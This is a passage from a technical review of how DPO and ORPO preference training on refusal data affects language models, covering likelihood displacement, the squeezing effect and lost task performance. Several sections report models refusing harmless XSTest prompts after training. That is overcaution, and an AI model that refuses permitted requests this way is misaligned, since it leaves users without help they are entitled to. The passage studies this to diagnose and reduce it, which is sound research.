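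3. After it, the words are the same again but the contexts differ. The analysis assumes that the model is more confident of the shared ending after the chosen word than after the rejected one. Training pushes harder on a token when the model is less confident of it, so the downward push from the rejected response wins and the ending becomes less likely in the chosen response too.

A longer shared ending should therefore lower the chosen response's probability further. To test this, Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to label short statements as positive or negative. The chosen response gave the right label and the rejected one the wrong label. The chosen response's log-probability rose when the response was only the label. It fell when the word "sentiment" followed the label, and fell further when the response also added "based on my judgement".

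The ordering matches the analysis, but in the two versions where the chosen response lost probability, the measured gradients did not satisfy the inequality that should produce that loss. Yuan and colleagues suspect that their approximation, which treats each step as very small, is too loose. The inner product is therefore better evidence of which pairs are at greater risk than of whether the chosen response in a given pair will lose probability.

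### Where the lost probability goes

Likelihood displacement occurs when the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls along with the loss. Razin and colleagues call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse. They examine the model's internals to determine which responses gain probability.

At each position, a language model turns the text so far into a vector (a list of numbers) called the hidden embedding. It also stores a vector for each token in its vocabulary, called the token's unembedding. The model scores each token by taking the inner product of the hidden embedding and the token's unembedding, and tokens with higher scores get higher probabilities.

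Suppose the unembedding vector is (−3, 1) for "No", (−4, 0) for "Never" and (3, 1) for "Yes". Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction of their difference, (1, 1). A move of exactly (1, 1) changes the score of "No" by −2, "Never" by −4 and "Yes" by +4. "No" gains on "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" gains on both. This happens because "No" and "Never" share most of their meaning, and subtracting one vector from the other removes the shared part.

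In a real model, training also changes the unembeddings, which pushes the chosen token's probability up. Whether that probability rises or falls overall depends on which effect is larger. For one-token responses, Razin and colleagues proved that it falls more when the chosen token's unembedding is more aligned with the rejected token's, and when the unembeddings of other likely tokens align with the difference between the two. The tokens whose unembeddings align most with that difference gain the most log-probability.

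They tested this on prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. After SFT on the preferred tokens, they trained each model with DPO on a single prompt with one preferred and one dispreferred token. The table gives the probability of the preferred token before DPO and after its largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Training preference | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
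|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | another form of "no"; several forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | other forms of "no"; "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | other forms of "sure"; "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

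The size of a drop in log-probability is a poor guide to the damage. The largest fall in the table, in which Llama-3-8B almost stopped answering "Yes", was harmless because the tokens that gained probability included "yes" and "Yes" with a leading space, which mean the same thing. Gemma-2B's fall was much smaller, from 0.65 to 0.44, but it was worse because words with the opposite meaning gained probability.

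These runs also show that the preferred answer's probability can fall without the causes earlier papers had blamed, which were limited model capacity, conflicts between many training examples, long responses and the SFT stage before DPO. The preferred answer lost nearly all of its probability in an 8-billion-parameter model trained on one prompt with a one-token answer, and similar falls occurred in models without the SFT stage. Each of those factors could still make the problem worse.

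### Scoring a preference pair

For longer responses, the hidden embeddings matter as well, because the model produces a new one at every token. Razin and colleagues summarise their effect in the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES}_x(y_w, y_l) = \langle S_w, S_l \rangle - \lVert S_w \rVert^2$$

$S_w$ is the sum of the hidden embeddings that the model uses to predict each token of the chosen response, and $S_l$ is the same sum for the rejected response. The score is the inner product of $S_w$ and $S_l$ minus the squared length of $S_w$. If $S_w$ is (3, 1) and $S_l$ is (4, 2), the score is 14 − 10, or 4. If $S_l$ is instead (1, −2), the score is 1 − 10, or −9. A higher score means that the model represents the two responses more similarly, and it should accompany a larger fall in the probability of the chosen response.

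The CHES formula closely resembles Yuan and colleagues' condition, but uses embeddings instead of gradients. Both groups start from the same equation for how the chosen log-probability changes. Razin and colleagues then expand it in terms of the model's vectors and simplify it by setting certain coefficients to 1. The true coefficients vary between −2 and 2 and are mostly positive in the models and datasets they checked. CHES is therefore an approximation for ranking pairs, and a score above zero does not prove that a particular response will lose probability.

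The score worked well as a ranking. Razin and colleagues scored every pair in UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and selected groups of 512 pairs at five points between the lowest and highest scores. They then trained a fresh copy of each model on each group. The chosen responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores, and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the falls. Surface wording therefore predicts the falls less well in ordinary data than in the controlled label experiment on GPT-2.

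Hidden embeddings in current models nearly always have positive inner products with one another, so a long rejected response adds many positive terms to the score. A brief refusal paired with a long harmful answer could score highly because of the answer's length alone. For their work on refusals, Razin and colleagues therefore used a version of the score that divides by the lengths of the responses, and filtered training pairs with it.

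### When refusal training reduces refusals

Razin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO solely to make them refuse unsafe requests. They used the SORRY-Bench pairs described earlier, over 70% of which contained two refusals.

On the training prompts, Llama's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell similarly on held-out prompts. The log-probability of the chosen responses also fell, and the models complied with some requests that they had refused in both of their original sampled responses.

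This resembles the fall in the probability of "No" when the alternative was "Never". Two refusals share much of their meaning, so training a model to prefer one over the other does little to keep it refusing. Refusal rates also fell when both responses were non-refusals, so the common factor was that the two responses were of the same type. When Razin and colleagues trained each model separately on the pairs with two refusals and on those with two non-refusals, refusal rates fell in both cases by about as much as they had on the full dataset.

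The researchers also trained the models on a different set of responses to SORRY-Bench prompts, which many models had generated and humans had labelled. Training on these pairs raised the probability of the chosen responses, and the refusal rate did not collapse. DPO on refusal data therefore does not always make refusals less likely. The risk is greatest when a developer samples both responses from a model that already refuses most of the time, which is a cheap and common way to build a dataset.

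Adding pairs that reject needless refusals could weaken the refusals that other pairs favour. Razin and colleagues' analysis of one-token responses shows that when a token is chosen for one prompt and rejected for another, training on the second prompt usually lowers the token's probability on the first. Full refusals may behave similarly, but the proof covers only one-token responses, and the experiment included no pairs that reject needless refusals.

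### What happens as training continues

Razin and colleagues' theory describes the change at any single moment. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, looked instead at how training develops over time. The name refers to three effects:

- **Drastic drop:** the probability of the rejected response falls much faster than that of the chosen response changes.
- **Degradation:** the training gradually stops improving the chosen response and does little but suppress the rejected one.
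- **Dispersion:** both responses lose probability, and responses outside the training pairs gain it.

Their argument uses the slope of the loss with respect to each probability. For one pair, the ratio of the two slopes is

$$\frac{\partial L / \partial \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\partial L / \partial \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)} = -\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}$$

In outcome A from the earlier table, the slope for the rejected refusal was twice as steep as the slope for the chosen response at the start and ten times as steep at the end. When β is below 1, the slope for the rejected refusal grows without limit as its probability approaches zero, while the slope for the chosen response shrinks towards zero.

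This argument is weaker than it looks because training changes the model's parameters, not the probabilities directly. The DPO loss pushes the log-probabilities of the two responses equally hard in opposite directions, whatever their current probabilities. Much of the imbalance comes from measuring in plain probabilities, where a change of 0.01 is a small fraction of 0.60 but half of 0.02. Yan and colleagues find in their appendix that the gradients of the two responses are of similar scale for single tokens, but they maintain that the three effects still operate over whole responses.

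In a small simulation, Yan and colleagues used DPO to train a network with four prompts and ten possible responses. Four responses served as chosen ones, four as rejected ones, and two never appeared in the training pairs. Early in training, the chosen responses gained probability and the rejected ones lost it. Later, the chosen responses began to lose probability too, and the two unseen responses gained it. A developer who checked only the early phase would miss the problem. Yan and colleagues describe the simulation as an exaggerated version of what happens in language models. It repeats the same few examples for up to 2,000 epochs, while real DPO often makes a single pass through the data.

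### Where the three explanations agree and differ

All three groups attribute the fall in the chosen response's probability to the same two facts. The loss depends only on the difference between two log-probabilities, and the chosen and rejected responses depend on the same parameters. All three also expect the problem to be worse when the responses are similar. Yan and colleagues' explanation also relies on this similarity, because a vanishing gradient on the chosen response would not by itself lower its probability. They attribute the drop to the tokens and patterns that the chosen response shares with the rejected one.

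*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) offers a later explanation, based on the responses outside the preference pair. DPO treats the log-ratio between the model and its reference as a reward, but its loss does not normalise that reward across all possible responses. The loss therefore allows a large shift of probability to responses outside the pair. This is compatible with the gradient analyses, which explain what drives the shift.

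In normal training, DPO can raise or lower the probability of a one-token chosen response, depending on the model and the words. Yuan and colleagues proved that the probability must rise, and it did on GPT-2, but their proof holds the hidden embeddings fixed and lets only the final layer learn. Razin and colleagues saw the probability fall by as much as 0.96. They also proved much the same result as Yuan and colleagues under the same restriction, and argue from it that the squeezing effect, a shift of probability towards outputs that are already likely, cannot fully explain displacement.

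Researchers disagree about where the lost probability goes. Yan and colleagues write that it spreads randomly among unseen responses. The single-token experiments count against that, because particular words gained probability and the theory links those words to the direction of training. For whole responses, the question is still open. Razin and colleagues say that it is hard to describe in general which responses gain, so in their refusal experiment they sort the outputs into refusals and non-refusals.

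The two studies also give conflicting evidence on where the pairs should come from. Yan and colleagues recommend on-policy pairs, in which the model being trained has written both responses. They argue that the rejected responses in these pairs start out more probable and so take longer to collapse. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, however, on-policy pairs caused refusals to collapse, while responses from a range of other models did not. How the pairs were selected probably explains the difference, and the contrast between the two responses may matter more than which model wrote them. For their maths data, Yan and colleagues sampled eight answers per problem, kept the best and the worst, and dropped problems where the answers were all good or all bad. Razin and colleagues sampled two responses and kept them even when both were refusals.

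### Does displacement explain lost task performance?

The refusal experiment measured how often models refused unsafe requests, but did not test whether they got worse at maths, reading or factual questions. It shows a failure to refuse harmful requests, which is one of the three outcomes that can be confused here. When displacement lowers the probability of refusals, a model refuses less, so this cannot explain the rise in over-refusal that Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues found in Llama 70B. Their pairs also set an unsafe answer against a safe one, and pairs that differ so clearly should be less prone to displacement.

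Later work sometimes treats the refusal result as evidence of a general problem. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) calls displacement a critical issue and illustrates it with Gemma's lost refusals. Razin and colleagues are more careful, noting that DPO and similar methods have often improved instruction following and benchmark scores, which suggests that displacement is often harmless in those settings and needs no remedy.

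Razin and colleagues make one direct connection between displacement and skills. Several earlier papers had found that DPO tends to lower maths and reasoning scores, and Razin and colleagues suggest that this counts as catastrophic displacement. Few responses to a maths problem are correct, so almost all the probability that a correct answer loses will go to wrong ones. The reasoning is sensible, but it is an interpretation of other people's results, and it applies most naturally when the chosen responses are correct solutions.

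Yan and colleagues come closest to testing that case. They trained two Baichuan2 models with DPO on 5,826 pairs of answers to maths problems and varied where the answers in each pair came from. The reference solutions came with the dataset, and the weaker answers came from Qwen1.5-7B, an older model. GPT-4 then marked the trained models' answers to two sets of maths problems. The table gives the average percentage of answers that received full marks, which required correct working and a correct result.

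| Chosen response | Rejected response | 13B model | 33B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | | 32.2 | 44.5 |
| Baichuan2 | Baichuan2 | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Reference solution | Baichuan2 | 32.9 | 44.2 |
| Baichuan2 | Qwen | 28.3 | 44.5 |
| Reference solution | Qwen | 26.8 | 46.6 |

The 13B model lost 5.4 points when trained with reference solutions as the chosen responses and Qwen's answers as the rejected ones. The test sets contain about 3,000 problems in total, so the sampling error is about one point and the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The same pairs raised the 33B model's score by 2.1 points. The theory doesn't obviously explain why the smaller model got worse and the larger one improved.

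The 13B model's gain of 4.9 points is also hard to interpret, because it may partly come from learning from a stronger model. The pairs labelled as on-policy came from the 33B model, since the 13B model could not produce enough good answers. Yan and colleagues argue that the two models' outputs are similar enough for this not to matter.

The experiment shows that DPO can make a model worse at the task in its preference pairs, but not that refusal pairs would also make it worse at such a task. Likelihood displacement, as Razin and colleagues define it, concerns only chosen responses, and the chosen responses in a refusal dataset do not include correct answers to school maths problems. The model could therefore stay as good at maths while the chosen refusals lose probability, or get worse at maths while they gain it.

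Their theory does include one way that training on one prompt can affect others. For one-token responses, it pushes the model towards the same chosen token on another prompt if the two prompts' hidden embeddings have a positive inner product. The inner product was positive for every pair of prompts in the part of the dataset they checked. If the effect extends to full responses, refusal training could make refusals more likely on unrelated prompts, but that would be over-refusal rather than a loss of arithmetic ability.

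To test whether DPO on refusal pairs makes a model lose its maths skill, researchers would need to measure its accuracy, its number of refusals and the log-probability of correct maths solutions before and after training. They would also need to compare training on pairs with high CHES scores with training on pairs with low scores. If maths accuracy fell equally after both, displacement of the refusals would be an unlikely cause.

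## How does training on refusals reach ordinary tasks?

A language model answers every prompt with the same parameters. When DPO adjusts them to make a refusal more likely on a harmful prompt, the model's answers to maths and coding prompts change too, even if the training data contain no maths or code. A single preference pair usually changes those answers very little, but refusal datasets contain hundreds or thousands of pairs.

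Training on refusals can lower scores on ordinary tasks in three ways. The model can assign less probability to correct answers, it can start refusing harmless requests, or it can lose the ability to answer in the expected format, or even the knowledge the answer requires.

### How one training example changes the answer to another prompt

Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, break the effect of a single training step into three factors. Suppose the model takes one step on a training prompt $x_u$ with the response $y_u$, and someone then gives it a different prompt, $x_o$. For one-token responses, the log-probabilities on $x_o$ change by approximately

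$$\Delta \ln \pi(y \mid x_o) \approx -\eta\, A(x_o)\, K(x_o, x_u)\, G(x_u, y_u)$$

where η is the learning rate. It is easiest to read the factors from right to left.

- $G$ is the push that the loss applies to the token scores on the training prompt. In SFT, it equals the model's predicted probabilities minus the target, which is 1 for the desired token and 0 for all others. If "Sorry" is the desired token and has a probability of 0.30, its entry in $G$ is −0.70, and the minus sign in the formula turns this into an upward push.
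- $K$ measures how strongly a push on $x_u$ affects the scores on $x_o$. It is the product of the gradients of the scores on the two prompts, so it is large when both prompts depend on the same parameters in similar ways.
- $A$ converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities. It subtracts the average score change, weighted by the current probabilities, because the probabilities must still sum to one.

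Ren and Sutherland first illustrate this with a network that recognises handwritten digits. Training on an image of a 4 raises the probability of the label "4" for other images of 4s and for images of 9s, which look similar. It barely changes the predictions for images that look different.

Suppose $K$ passes on a tenth of every push from a harmful prompt to a maths prompt, and η is 1. A step that raises the score of "Sorry" by 0.70 on the harmful prompt then raises it by 0.07 on the maths prompt. If "Sorry" had a probability of 0.001 as the first word of a maths answer, the step raises that to about 0.0011. A hundred steps of that size would multiply its odds by roughly a thousand. In practice the push would weaken well before then, because $G$ shrinks as refusals become likely on the harmful prompts.

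For DPO, the formula has one term for the chosen response and another, with the opposite sign, for the rejected one. Both terms shrink once the model separates the pair better than its reference does. For longer responses, the effects of all the tokens add up, and $K$ also depends on the text of the responses.

How much refusal training affects maths therefore depends largely on $K$ between harmful requests and maths problems. Computing $K$ directly for a language model takes too much compute, so Ren and Sutherland estimated a lower bound from observed changes in probability. They assumed that the relative influence of one example on others stays fairly stable during training, and their estimates supported this for both SFT and DPO. But they used general preference data, so their results do not show how large $K$ is between a harmful request and a maths problem.

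### The squeezing effect

Lowering the probability of one output can also lower the probability of others that don't appear in the loss. Suppose a model has four options for its next token, and training lowers the probability of the least likely one, D, with a step size of 2. The table also shows the same step for a model that assigns all four options equal probability.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
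| Peaked model, before | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Peaked model, after | 0.874 | 0.092 | 0.033 | 0.0004 |
| Flat model, before | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Flat model, after | 0.319 | 0.319 | 0.319 | 0.043 |

In the peaked model, the scores of A, B and C rise by twice their probabilities, or 1.40, 0.40 and 0.18, while D's score falls by 1.98. Because A's score rises much more than B's, B loses more than half its probability once the four probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. D started with a probability of only 0.01, so nearly all of A's gain comes from B and C, which training did not target.

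Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. For a simple classifier, they prove that the output being pushed down always loses probability and the most likely of the other outputs always gains it. They also find that the effect tends to be stronger when the model's probabilities are concentrated on a few outputs and when the output being pushed down is already unlikely. Refusal data can easily meet both conditions. If a model already refuses most harmful requests, a harmful answer written by another model is an unlikely output, and DPO pushes it down further.

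DPO also pushes the chosen response up, which can cancel the squeeze. If both responses are single tokens following the same prompt, the predicted probabilities in the two pushes cancel out, leaving a push of +2 on the chosen token and −2 on the rejected one. If C is chosen and D is rejected in the peaked model, A falls to about 0.45 and C rises to about 0.42. With longer responses, the probabilities no longer cancel exactly once the two texts diverge. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that squeezing becomes more complicated in real training, and experiments are needed to show whether it matters there.

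#### DPO and SFT compared

Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples from each of two general preference datasets. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the probabilities of many kinds of response, including rephrasings of the chosen and rejected responses, answers to other questions and scrambled words.

During SFT, the chosen responses steadily gained probability. Rephrasings of them gained a little at first and then declined, while scrambled words declined throughout. During DPO, almost every tracked response lost probability, and at similar learning rates probability fell much faster than under SFT. DPO followed ten epochs of SFT, so the model's output distribution was probably already more peaked when DPO began. This starting point, rather than the loss function, may explain some of the difference.

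To find out where the probability went, the researchers looked at the most likely token at each position of the chosen response. Over eight epochs of DPO, the total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63. This gain of 50 was larger than the gain of 40 that the chosen responses got from eight epochs of SFT. The squeezing effect predicts such a rise, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that the effect could also explain why some models start repeating phrases after preference training.

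None of this shows that squeezing makes a model worse at maths. On the training prompt, squeezing doesn't change which token is most likely, so a model that always picks the most likely token would give the same answer. If the model samples tokens according to their probabilities, squeezing makes its answers less varied, which hurts when the correct step was the second most likely option.

The push that $K$ carries over to the maths prompt depends on which tokens were likely on the harmful prompt, even though tokens can rank differently by probability on the maths prompt. In a model that already refuses, the most likely opening on a harmful prompt is the start of a refusal. The formula therefore suggests that pushing down unlikely harmful answers could also make refusals more likely on similar prompts, including harmless ones.

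### When refusals spread to harmless requests

Ren and Sutherland found more direct evidence that training on a response to one prompt can make that response more likely for other prompts. As SFT went on, their models gave steadily more probability, for each question, to the chosen responses for other training questions. They suggest that this explains one kind of hallucination, in which a model answers one question with material from another. In a refusal dataset, most of those other responses are refusals, so the same process could make a model decline requests it should answer.

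Kumarage, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs*, measured over-refusal before and after a DPO stage. They started with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, which had no safety training. They first ran SFT on about equal numbers of safety and general examples, in which the model reasons about a set of safety policies before it responds. For the DPO stage, they sampled the chosen responses directly from this model. To get the rejected responses, they added a misleading statement to the prompt to steer the model towards unsafe reasoning.

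| Percentage | Original model | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest safe prompts answered | 98.80 | 91.84 | 80.67 |
| MMLU accuracy, five subjects | 35.42 | 34.51 | 33.07 |
| Safe responses to real users' unsafe prompts | 31.00 | 85.95 | 94.22 |
| Safe responses to jailbreak prompts | 51.09 | 94.04 | 94.91 |

The DPO stage more than doubled over-refusal, from about 8% of XSTest's safe prompts to about 19%, while MMLU accuracy fell by only 1.4 points. Five of MMLU's 57 subjects have too few questions for a change of that size to be distinguishable from chance. DPO added little to jailbreak resistance, which SFT had already raised to 94%.

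The stable MMLU score does not show that DPO left the model's knowledge intact. The model scored less than 10 points above chance before DPO, so it had little measurable knowledge to lose. The grader accepted only a single unambiguous letter, so some of the answers it marked wrong could be formatting failures.

Over-refusal became much worse when Kumarage and colleagues built preference pairs the usual way, by sampling several responses and ranking them with a safety classifier. The model then answered as few as 51.82% of XSTest prompts, while its safety score reached 100%. The chosen and rejected reasoning in these pairs followed the safety policies almost equally well.

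Razin and colleagues found the opposite when their pairs contained similar responses, as their models began to refuse less. The difference may come from how the responses were ranked. A safety classifier consistently scores the more cautious of two safe responses higher, whereas Razin and colleagues used a general reward model to choose between two refusals. This is only a guess, because the models and the form of the responses also differed. But the two results show that training on near-identical pairs can raise or lower refusal rates.

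#### Heavy over-refusal with unchanged maths scores

A more recent experiment also tested maths and coding. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, trained three released models with DPO on 5,406 pairs of responses, one safe and one unsafe. The table shows percentages before and after DPO. HumanEval is a set of programming problems, and the attack success rate is measured on prompts that tell the model not to refuse.

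| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-refusal on XSTest | 47.6 → 69.2 | 10.8 → 8.8 | 3.2 → 5.2 |
| MMLU | 57.6 → 58.2 | 65.2 → 62.4 | 75.0 → 75.2 |
| GSM8K | 61.5 → 62.5 | 80.5 → 80.0 | 94.5 → 94.5 |
| HumanEval | 66.0 → 66.0 | 82.0 → 78.0 | 76.0 → 70.0 |
| Attack success rate | 34.9 → 0.3 | 29.7 → 0.0 | 21.7 → 4.8 |

After DPO, the smallest model refused 69.2% of XSTest's safe prompts, up from 47.6%, yet it solved school maths problems as well as before. This increase accounts for the whole rise in average over-refusal across the three models, from 20.5% to 27.7%, because the small changes in the other two cancel out. The training made all three models much harder to attack, so the steady maths scores do not simply reflect training that had no effect.

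These benchmarks can only rule out large losses. Judging by the printed scores, Guan and colleagues probably used 500 MMLU questions, 200 GSM8K problems and 50 HumanEval problems. If so, the largest model's 6-point drop in coding is a difference of three problems, and the sampling error for the smallest model's GSM8K score is more than 3 points. DPO was also brief, taking about 42 steps for the smallest model over two epochs with 256 pairs in each batch.

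The absolute rates of over-refusal are less certain than the changes. The judge model counted responses that refused or "significantly avoided" helping, a broad definition that can include vague answers. On another set of 200 harmless prompts, the untrained 1.5B model refused only 21% to 24% of the time.

In this experiment, refusals seem to have spread mainly to prompts that resemble harmful ones. XSTest's safe prompts share words such as "kill" with harmful prompts, unlike a problem about the price of apples. This fits Ren and Sutherland's formula, in which the effect of training on one prompt on the response to another depends on how similarly the model treats the two, though nobody measured this similarity ($K$) here.

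The damage to a developer's product therefore depends on what users ask. If 5% of requests to a homework assistant look suspicious, and the refusal rate for those requests rises by 21.6 percentage points, the assistant will decline about one more request in a hundred. In a tool that advises pharmacists on overdoses, 60% of requests might look suspicious, so the same rise would mean about 13 more refusals in a hundred requests, and GSM8K scores would not reflect the increase in either product.

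Over-refusal lowers an ordinary benchmark score only if the model refuses the benchmark's own questions, as happened in *SafeLawBench*.

### Forgotten answer formats and forgotten knowledge

In an earlier experiment, Yang, Jia and colleagues (2024) tested how much a model forgot of a task it had just learned. In *Orthogonal Finetuning for Direct Preference Optimization*, they trained Llama-3-8B on eight sets of common-sense questions. They then trained it on general instructions and used several preference methods on UltraFeedback, which is not a refusal dataset. The experiment was part of their testing of RoPO, a remedy that restricts how the weights can change.

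Average accuracy was 85.04% after the task training and 83.84% after DPO. The largest drop after DPO on any one set was 4.1 points, on OpenBookQA. Two related methods lowered average accuracy far more. It was 76.22% after KTO, which does not learn from pairs, and 70.35% after R-DPO, which is DPO with an added penalty for long responses.

Yang and colleagues examined some responses from models whose performance had declined. Some gave the content of an option when the task required its label, and others were replies such as "Sorry, I don't know." They conclude that the models had partly forgotten the task's format and had become worse at understanding questions. They do not report how common either kind of response was, or how many came from the DPO model.

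The scores on individual test sets support the explanation about format. R-DPO lowered the model's BoolQ score from 74.22% to 25.27%, but its PIQA score only from 86.72% to 84.66%. BoolQ consists of yes/no questions, so guessing should score around 50%. A model that had lost its knowledge but still answered yes or no would not normally do so much worse than that, so many of its BoolQ responses were probably non-answers or in a form that the scoring did not accept. After ORPO, the model averaged 81.38%, and its losses were also uneven. It dropped about 11 points on BoolQ and WinoGrande and changed much less elsewhere.

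The comparison with DPO is harder to interpret because average accuracy was only 57.90% after SFT on general instructions. Yang and colleagues describe SFT followed by preference training, but they do not say clearly which model each method started from. If DPO started from the SFT model, it raised accuracy by 26 points, even though UltraFeedback does not teach these tasks. That would mean SFT had left most of the model's knowledge intact but made it harder to use.

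#### Longer answers and rearranged weights

Yang and colleagues also found that DPO made responses longer. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, the average length rose from 790 to 1,347 for a Mistral model and from 842 to 1,144 for a Llama model. They argue that DPO suppresses everything in the rejected response, including the token that marks its end, and so makes the model slower to stop. A benchmark with a strict length limit would cut off more of these longer answers.

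Yang and colleagues' explanation for lost knowledge concerns the angles between the model's weight vectors. Earlier work on image models suggested that these angles store some of a network's knowledge. Yang and colleagues found that DPO made the vectors bunch more tightly in the middle and upper layers. Their arrangement generally changed more when β was lower. These measurements do not show that the rearrangement caused the wrong answers.

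#### Forgetting without preference pairs

Other kinds of training can cause the same losses. Kumarage and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by SFT on existing safe responses and general answers, without rejected responses. Its MMLU accuracy fell from 75.78% to 55.73%, but it still answered 98% of XSTest's safe prompts. A model that answers nearly all suspicious-sounding questions is unlikely to refuse a fifth of MMLU, so over-refusal probably explains little of this drop. The researchers attribute the losses in their SFT experiments to both over-refusal and catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a model learned earlier. Answers that didn't clearly choose a letter may also have contributed.

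A small model can lose much of its maths score through further training alone, without refusals or rejected responses. Guan and colleagues fine-tuned the original 1.5B model, before any DPO, on 20,000 general instruction examples unrelated to safety. Its GSM8K accuracy fell from 61.5% to 41.0%, while MMLU stayed within half a point. The two larger models lost between 1.5 and 3.5 points on GSM8K. Fine-tuning the small model took about 310 steps, compared with about 42 for DPO, so these results do not show that DPO reduces accuracy less per step.

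### Telling the causes apart

Sorting the outputs, as described earlier, separates refusals and unreadable answers from readable attempts. Researchers need to count replies such as "Sorry, I don't know" separately, because they may reflect uncertainty about the answer rather than caution about harm. Two further measurements, taken before and after refusal training, help to show whether the model still has the skill.

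One method is to score answers by probability, without having the model write anything. Researchers compute the log-probability of the correct answer and several wrong ones, then check whether the correct answer still ranks first. For maths, the wrong answers could be faulty solutions that the model wrote before refusal training. The ranking matters more than the correct answer's log-probability, which can fall simply because the model now prefers a different style. Researchers should also score the full text of each answer, not only its first letter.

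A second check is to supply the answer format, for example by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. If accuracy returns to its earlier level, the model still has the skill and had only stopped presenting its answers as the task requires. Starting the model's reply with words such as "The answer is" can have the same effect, but it also skips the point at which the model would have refused, so a recovery could mean that either the format or refusals had caused the drop.

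| Cause of the lower score | Refusals on the task | Rank of the correct answer | Accuracy with worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals have spread | rise | similar | stays low if the model still refuses |
| Answer format forgotten | similar | similar | recovers |
| Skill or knowledge lost | similar | falls | stays low |

Real models may show a mixture of these patterns. If the correct answer's rank falls, researchers can test whether refusal pairs are responsible. They can take one small DPO step on a batch of these pairs and measure how the log-probabilities of correct and faulty maths solutions change. This estimates the carry-over to maths in Ren and Sutherland's formula. Repeating the step with harmless preference pairs would show whether the effect on maths is specific to refusals or occurs with any preference training.

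## Does ORPO avoid the problem?

ORPO mostly avoids the fall in the chosen response's probability that DPO can cause, because its loss includes SFT on that response. But most chosen responses in a refusal dataset are refusals, so the SFT term helps preserve refusals and does not directly preserve maths ability or factual knowledge. In two recent studies, ORPO-trained models scored lower on ordinary tasks than models trained in other ways, but neither study isolates the effect of the loss.

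### The ORPO loss

DPO uses the log-probability of a whole response, but ORPO uses the average per token, so a long response doesn't count as unlikely merely because it is long. For a response of $m$ tokens, Hong and colleagues define $P$ by

$$\ln P(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{t=1}^{m} \ln \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The three-token response from the first section, with token probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, has a $P$ of about 0.71. The odds of a response are $P/(1-P)$, so a $P$ of 0.8 gives odds of 4. Writing $P_w$ and $P_l$ for the chosen and rejected responses, the loss for one pair is

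$$L_{\text{ORPO}} = L_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda L_{\text{OR}}$$

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\ln P_w, \qquad L_{\text{OR}} = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\ln \frac{P_w/(1-P_w)}{P_l/(1-P_l)}\right)$$

The odds-ratio loss, $L_{\text{OR}}$, falls as the odds of the chosen response rise relative to those of the rejected one. The developer picks λ, the weight on this loss. Hong and colleagues used values between 0.1 and 0.25 for their main models.

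Suppose training lowers $P$ for both responses, but lowers it more for the rejected one. The table shows how this changes the loss when λ is 0.1.

| | Chosen $P$ | Rejected $P$ | SFT loss | Odds-ratio loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.223 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| After | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.693 | 0.105 | 0.704 |

The odds ratio rises from 4 to 9, so the odds-ratio loss falls by more than half. But the SFT loss triples, so the total loss rises from 0.245 to 0.704. ORPO training therefore pushes against this change, whereas DPO would push towards it if the two responses were equally long. In this example, the total loss would fall only if λ were above about 4.

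ORPO also gives different losses to the two outcomes that had identical DPO losses in the earlier two-refusal example. If each refusal is a single token, outcome A, where the chosen refusal's probability fell from 0.60 to 0.30, has an ORPO loss of 1.21. Outcome B, where it rose to 0.80, has a loss of 0.23. ORPO should therefore be less likely than DPO to reduce refusals when both responses in a pair are refusals.

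### Why the chosen response usually gains

The gradient shows how strongly each step pushes on the two responses. The log-odds of a response are $\ln P - \ln(1-P)$, and their gradient works out as the gradient of $\ln P$ divided by $1-P$. A training step therefore moves the parameters in the direction

$$\nabla \ln P_w + \lambda\,\delta \left( \frac{\nabla \ln P_w}{1-P_w} - \frac{\nabla \ln P_l}{1-P_l} \right)$$

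$$\delta = \frac{1}{1 + \text{odds}_w/\text{odds}_l}$$

The first term comes from SFT. The bracket raises the chosen response and lowers the rejected one, and δ shrinks the bracket as the chosen response pulls ahead. (Hong and colleagues print the gradient of the odds-ratio loss without the loss's minus sign. They also write that dividing by $1-P$ amplifies the gradient when $P$ is low, but the factor actually grows with $P$, from 1.1 at a $P$ of 0.1 to 10 at 0.9.)

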